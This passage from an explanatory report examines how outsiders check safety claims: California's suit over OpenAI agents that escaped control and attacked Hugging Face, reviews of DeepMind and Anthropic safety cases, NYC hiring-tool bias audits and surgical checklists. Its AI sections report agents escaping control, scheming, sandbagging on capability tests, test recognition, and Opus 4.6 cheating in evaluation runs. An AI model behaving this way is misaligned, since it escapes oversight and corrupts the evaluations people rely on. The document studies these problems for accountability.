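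California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

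These are allegations, and Johnson (2026) had asked OpenAI for a response when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* appeared. OpenAI has itself disclosed the escape and the attack. It is harder to establish what the company had promised about its safeguards and whether it kept those promises, because that requires internal records. The Attorney General says OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state that can legally demand evidence has had trouble getting much more than the public documents that Wang and colleagues used.

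## Safety cases, and what outside reviewers found in them

A safety case is meant to give outsiders the reasons for a company's conclusion. They can check whether the published reasons support the conclusion even if they cannot see the company's internal records. Engineers wrote safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft long before AI companies began to publish similar arguments, and at least one of those earlier cases failed disastrously.

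### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim, which should name the system, its use and the conditions under which it is safe. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results. The writer must also explain why the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. A mistake in that step can invalidate the case even if all the evidence is sound.

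Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages, with a nurse checking each draft. The clinic will accept a dangerous error in at most 10 of every 10,000 replies. A safety case for the system might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | At this clinic, over the next year, dangerous errors will reach patients in at most 10 of every 10,000 replies |
| First sub-claim | The system makes a dangerous error in about 40 of every 10,000 drafts |
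| Evidence | Doctors found four such errors in 1,000 drafts |
| Second sub-claim | Nurses miss about 10% of dangerous errors |
| Evidence | Nurses missed five of the 50 errors that testers had planted |
| Reasoning | 10% of 40 is 4, which is below the limit of 10 |

A defeater is an objection that could overturn part of the argument. For example, the nurses may have known about the test and read more carefully than usual. If they miss half of the errors on a normal day, 20 of every 10,000 replies will contain an error, which is twice the limit. The sample of drafts is also small. Four errors in 1,000 drafts are consistent with a true rate of 1%, which would put the clinic exactly at its limit even if the nurses caught errors as reliably as they did in the test. Patients may also start asking about subjects that the 1,000 drafts did not cover.

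The writer can answer a defeater by adding evidence or narrowing the top claim. If neither is possible, the writer can leave the defeater open, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the clinic should accept that risk.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, spent two years investigating the loss for the British government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had escaped into a bay in the lower fuselage, where a pipe at about 400 degrees ignited it. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

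The Nimrod had a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team finished the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was marked both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology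 reported that Baber, who led that team, said the analysis had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable".

The details of this safety case were more informative than its conclusion. Anyone who looked up hazard H73 in BAE's work would have seen that the company had not finished assessing it. Under the ministry's guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, teams should now keep a record of hazards for the system's whole life, review it regularly and never delete an entry.

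Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for dangers, and the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. The aircraft's history should have worried them, because Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, who knew most about its condition, took no part in writing the safety case, and that very few even knew it existed.

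Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and sometimes had never seen the equipment. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure but rarely asked whether the argument was any good. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases, including that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice.

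Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", because someone asked to prove that an aircraft is safe tends to find reasons why it is. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. This avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no such goals. The argument has two premises:

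1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth (the ability to avoid human oversight) at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the first premise is true, DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. If the premise is false, a model might cause severe harm without either ability, and good test results would not rule that out.

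*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a review by six people, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. They then checked each step of the argument, worked out how the model might cause harm, and wrote three opposing arguments.

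The reviewers found little support for the first premise. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The paper labeled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had generally worked. They also judged that the paper's sources on situational awareness showed that it matters for safety, but not that a model needs it to cause severe harm.

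The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change.

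The second example falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both examples were also accidents, so they do not show that a deliberate saboteur could have escaped notice. But the CrowdStrike case undermines the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also shows that a harmful change can do its damage before anyone can respond, and when that happens, a saboteur does not need to hide it for long.

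### What the tests of Gemini supported

For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly at tasks meant to require stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. This is the same comparison as that between *a* and *b* in the formula for a label's predictive value.

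How strongly a failed test supports the claim that a model lacks an ability depends on whether the claim is about test conditions or real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time, and one that has it under test conditions fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the ability is missing, which is fairly strong evidence. But a model that could succeed in real use, with better tools and more background information, might still fail the test half the time. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely if the ability is missing in real use.

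Barrett and colleagues gave verbal ratings because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in deployment. The two reviewers who did this work found it useful for thinking about the evidence but did not find its outputs directly useful.

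The rating was weak partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particularly serious problem for a claim that a model can't do something, because a model hiding an ability would get the same low score as a model without it.

The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the safety case covered. The paper did not define severe harm. It limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and filters that might surround it. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the near future, but developers want models to become better at planning and understanding their situation because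 these abilities make products more useful. A safety case that depends on models lacking these abilities needs to state what evidence would invalidate it.

### Research paper or deployment decision

The published safety case may not have been meant to justify a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model. They still applied the standards they thought appropriate for a deployment that could have severe consequences, and they set out to show that the system was not safe. This is a sensible way to counter the bias of the people who wrote the safety case, but few research papers would pass such a review.

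Some of what the reviewers found missing may exist inside Google, since they contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They also faulted the safety case for departing from the format of Assurance 2.0, their chosen method, but this matters less than an unsupported premise. Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, helped create Assurance 2.0.

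DeepMind also made itself easier to criticize by publishing more than most companies do. Barrett and colleagues call the safety case unusually explicit about its reasoning, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters, and they praise DeepMind for releasing the tests. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Reviewers would have found far fewer errors if DeepMind had published only a brief assurance of safety, so the number of faults they find is a poor way to compare companies.

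The team raised many of its doubts when it first read the paper, before the structured work began. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering raised more of them. A quick reading by several experienced people might be worthwhile even without funding for four months of work, though it would probably have missed details such as the thin evidence behind the cited sources.

The reviewers did not test Gemini themselves. They showed that the published argument gives weak support to its conclusion, which may still be true.

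### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviewers had much better access to Anthropic. Anthropic's risk reports are structured much like safety cases, with a top claim, sub-claims and evidence. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a third review, which covered the risk that a model could automate research and development.

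| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that it is low | Mostly clear, overconfident in places |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several sub-claims weak |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research is very low | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |

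For the March review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 of Anthropic's claims. METR considered the information sufficient for all 14 claims it rated on that point, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. Anthropic's report would therefore score well on completeness despite the problems with its reasoning.

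METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It was concerned that the model might have recognized the tests and behaved differently. It also pointed to misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its own tests of how long a task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model. METR warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

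METR's questions to Anthropic produced information that was not in the report. Anthropic said that one set of experiments on covert behavior had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. The passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version made little difference to METR's conclusions.

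The review also changed Anthropic's report. After seeing a revised version in March, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. Barrett and colleagues had no such exchange with DeepMind, so they spent much of their time reconstructing what it might have meant. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

METR had access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR reports that it rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model, and that the change did not affect any major conclusion. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. When a company has a general veto, readers of a favorable review cannot know whether the company would have allowed an unfavorable one to appear. Anthropic did let METR disclose throughout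 that a review was under way.

### Agreeing with a claim but not with the argument

The May review is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a developer's conclusion but not its argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's evidence included a survey on how employees used the model, with only 16 respondents. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

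In March, METR would also have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which Opus 4.6 had caused no major incident. Such use is reasonable evidence about what a model can do, since thousands of users would probably notice a dramatic new ability, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. The people who assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway could cite 30 years of successful flights. Evidence from public use also arrives too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

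### A missing safeguard

In August 2026, Anthropic corrected part of its February risk report for reasons unrelated to METR's objections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from contractors who rate and test the company's models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 133 million exchanges.

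This part of the February report was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because the report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It later searched the exchanges with one of its models, and staff read 92 of the flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown.

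METR's three reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so they did not test whether outside reviewers would have caught this. Reading the argument closely would probably not have been enough, because a reviewer could reasonably have accepted the claim that filters were running. Someone would have had to send a prohibited request through a contractor's account to see whether the filters blocked it, or ask for a list of every route to the models and check each one. The auditors criticized at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry had neglected this kind of check. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a model are insufficient without evidence about the organization that runs it.

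### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Safety cases are common in industries with good safety records, as supporters often point out, but those industries also have inspectors, incident reporting, trained staff and decades of engineering experience, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contribute.

The research does little to separate these causes. In a study for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. Such a survey can show why practitioners think the method helps, but it cannot measure how many accidents the method prevents.

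Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries for *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* They suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to explain risks than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. They were responding partly to the criticism, also made by Haddon-Cave, that safety cases had sometimes encouraged box-ticking. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that the method could help both AI companies and regulators, and discuss what still has to happen before it can substantially inform decisions. They draw on its use in other industries and did not test whether it makes AI systems safer.

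A better study would be difficult to run. Where the law requires a safety case for every system, safe and dangerous systems will both have one, so having one doesn't predict whether a system is safe. Researchers would have to compare good safety cases with bad ones. Inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's provide only half of that comparison, because they begin with an accident. Nobody can tell from the Nimrod alone whether leaving 40% of hazards open was unusual, or whether other aircraft with equally poor safety cases flew without an accident until they were retired.

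Catastrophes are also too rare to serve as the outcome in a study of AI safety cases. Smaller claims, such as that a filter covers all traffic or that a model's cheating rate stays below a stated level, would be easier to score. METR has published ratings of 15 claims about Opus 4.6, so researchers could check whether the claims with weak reasoning turn out wrong more often than the others.

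## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144

DeepMind and Anthropic published their safety arguments voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of certain software they use to choose among job applicants. An independent auditor must compare how different groups fare, and the employer must post the results on its website. An applicant who reads them might reasonably expect to learn whether the software treats people fairly at that company.

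### What the law requires

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as a program that scores résumés. An employer may use one only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. It doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

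The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city does not approve auditors. The company that wants the audit chooses and hires the auditor. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer has the legal duty.

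Local Law 144 sets no passing score for the audit. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, because their recruiters treat the score differently. Outsiders can't see how recruiters treat it.

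### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If 400 men apply and the tool selects 200, the men's rate is 50%. If it selects 170 of 400 women, the women's rate is 42.5%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 42.5 / 50, or 0.85.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, auditors use the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. They calculate the ratios separately for two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two.

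Readers usually compare the impact ratios in these audits with 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines of 1978, which generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it.

Ratios for small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants. In a group of 20, it would select fewer than eight people about 13% of the time, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a large group selected at 50%. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, but the group has only 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of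 the data.

### Few employers posted anything

In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is not covered. It might also have ignored the law, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

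The replies from employers show how much depends on their own judgment. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. The last used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

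The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader search for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and found only 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

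An applicant can learn almost nothing from a missing bias audit, because a careful employer that avoids automated tools looks the same as one that hides a bad result. In the worked example of a label about stored messages, by contrast, a buyer had good reason to avoid systems without the label.

### Whether employers hide bad results

Employers have a reason not to post unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A posted audit with low impact ratios could help someone bring such a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might well advise it to risk the fine.

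In this first study, only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

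In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial or ethnic group or a combination of race and sex. Low ratios can be rare overall and still appear in many audits. A full audit covers 23 groups, so if nine in every 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, roughly 40% of audits would contain one. Still, many employers evidently post results that could raise legal concerns. The auditors' accounts are good evidence that some employers withhold audits, but nobody knows how many do, or how much worse the withheld results are.

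Employers often erased old audit results by posting the new audit at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool is in use.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and some employers do not ask. The city does not let auditors infer this information, so auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits were missing the information for some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

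Leaving out applicants who don't give their sex can change the result. Suppose that, in addition to the 400 men and 400 women in the earlier example, 100 men and 100 women applied without giving their sex, and the tool selected 50 of these men and 10 of these women.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 200 of 400 (50%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
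| Sex not recorded | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | – |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 0.72 |

The employer would publish 0.85, although the ratio for all applicants is 0.72. A smaller gap among the missing applicants could still put the true ratio below 0.8. With the men's rate unchanged, this would happen if the tool selected fewer than 30 of the 100 missing women. The error can also go the other way. If the tool had selected 50 of the missing women and 10 of the missing men, women would have had the higher rate overall, 44% against 42%, and the employer would still have published 0.85.

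Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the published ratios could be from the true ones. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are missing the information. If all the missing applicants belonged to that group, its selection rate would lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every missing applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. The researchers divided both limits by the published rate of the most selected group. For the women in the example, the limits are 170/600 and 370/600, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.23.

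Across the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That figure is still a worst case, because the lower limit treats all the missing applicants in a group as rejected. Neither percentage estimates how many tools have a true ratio below 0.8, but they show that a published ratio comfortably above 0.8 often can't rule out a true one below it.

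Employers must publish how many applicants are missing from the calculation, but not how many of those applicants the tool selected. Requiring the second number too would be a small but useful change to the rules. In the example, the tool selected 60 of the 200 missing applicants, or 30%, compared with 46% of the applicants whose sex was recorded. With that number, readers would at least know that the missing applicants were selected less often than the rest.

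### Invented data and invented verdicts

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce that data. Of the 44 reports, 16% relied on test data. One audit gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such audits produce the required table of ratios, but it's hard to see how they could reveal anything about the tool.

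Reports based on real applicants had simpler faults. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the rule specifies. Most of the audits with such ratios came from DCI Consulting Group, which had combined groups in a way that sometimes made a group with a lower selection rate the basis for comparison.

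The law sets no pass mark, so some companies set their own. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. These verdicts are easier to understand than a table of 23 ratios, but much less evidence supports them.

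Gerchick and one of her five co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring tools. But they published their data and code, so others can check the counts.

### The state comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

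*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The count is of problems, not companies, and nobody has established that all 17 were violations. But both sets of reviewers looked at the same 32 companies, so most of the difference in what they found must come from how closely they looked. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

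The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, because the city keeps no register of audits. All of them had posted something, so the comparison does not show how many employers should have posted an audit and did not.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but the complaints rarely reached it. The comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public services phone line, and 75% went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants can also hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that decides the law does not apply to it will not send them a notice.

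In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had received few complaints. The results of the comptroller's test calls may partly explain why there were so few.

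DCWP told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, get technical advice and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller had found, though it said it might review some.

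### New leadership in 2026

The city has since changed its overall approach to enforcement. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave the agency more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

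This removes one of DCWP's stated reasons for waiting for complaints. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits and fewer missing dates, but an employer could still comply fully by posting a ratio based mostly on other companies' applicants. The city is also still gathering basic information, since New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

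### What a ratio predicts about one employer

An employer may post an audit based on data pooled from many companies that use the same tool, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The companies need not be hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose one large employer has 9,000 male and 9,000 female applicants, and the tool selects half of each. At a smaller employer with 1,000 of each, it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6 at the smaller employer but 0.96 in the pooled data, and both companies may post the pooled figure. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither company, for example if most of the women apply to the one that selects a smaller share of its applicants.

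Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer they are interested in. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools with what appear to be the same results. They could not establish why, though one possible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the law allows.

Another weakness of the scoring rate is that it measures who scores above the median, and few employers would interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 13 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 7/13, or 0.54. Selection rates avoid this problem if they come from the employer's own decisions about whom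 to move forward, but not if they combine data from employers with different cut-offs.

A high ratio also does not show that a tool chooses well. A program that scored applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it may reflect differences in the applicants' qualifications, a fault in the tool, or both. The required ratios do not cover age, disability, or what human recruiters do before and after the tool scores applicants.

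The most useful audit would cover one employer's recent applicants for one kind of job, include few people of unknown sex or race, and apply the employer's actual cut-off. Its ratio would be a fair record of what the tool did there, and a reasonable forecast for the following year if the applicants, software and cut-off stayed much the same. But 62% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did not identify the job, so a reader could not tell whether such a forecast applied. Neither team of researchers could compare a published ratio with an employer's own hiring records, so the accuracy of these forecasts has not been measured. DCWP describes its requirements as a minimum, so auditors can already publish ratios at the employer's own cut-off.

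## Checklists in hospitals and at research conferences

Surgery allows a fuller test of self-declared compliance than hiring does, because researchers have studied what hospitals report about a safety checklist, what teams do in the operating room and what happens to patients. Machine-learning researchers also fill in checklists about their papers, and outsiders can compare the answers with the papers and their code.

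### Two studies of the same checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm a specific act, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others prompt the team to talk, such as by having everyone give their name and role.

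Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. They recorded deaths and complications before and after each hospital introduced the checklist, and both fell by more than a third.

Hospitals around the world soon adopted the surgical safety checklist. The health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, one ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after.

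| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Compliance | All six tracked steps done for 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% after June 2010 |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit but rules out anything like the near halving in the first study.

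Ontario's checklist compliance figures varied too little to distinguish between hospitals. Almost every large community hospital reported 99% or 100% in early 2013, and the lowest reported 91.6%. Yet complications fell significantly at six hospitals after they adopted the checklist and rose significantly at three. These differences may mean little, because about five hospitals in 101 would show a significant change by chance.

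### What observers add

The Ontario hospitals reported their own figures. Each usually appointed a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether the team had completed the checklist. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial accompanying the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* took its title from his doubts about such figures.

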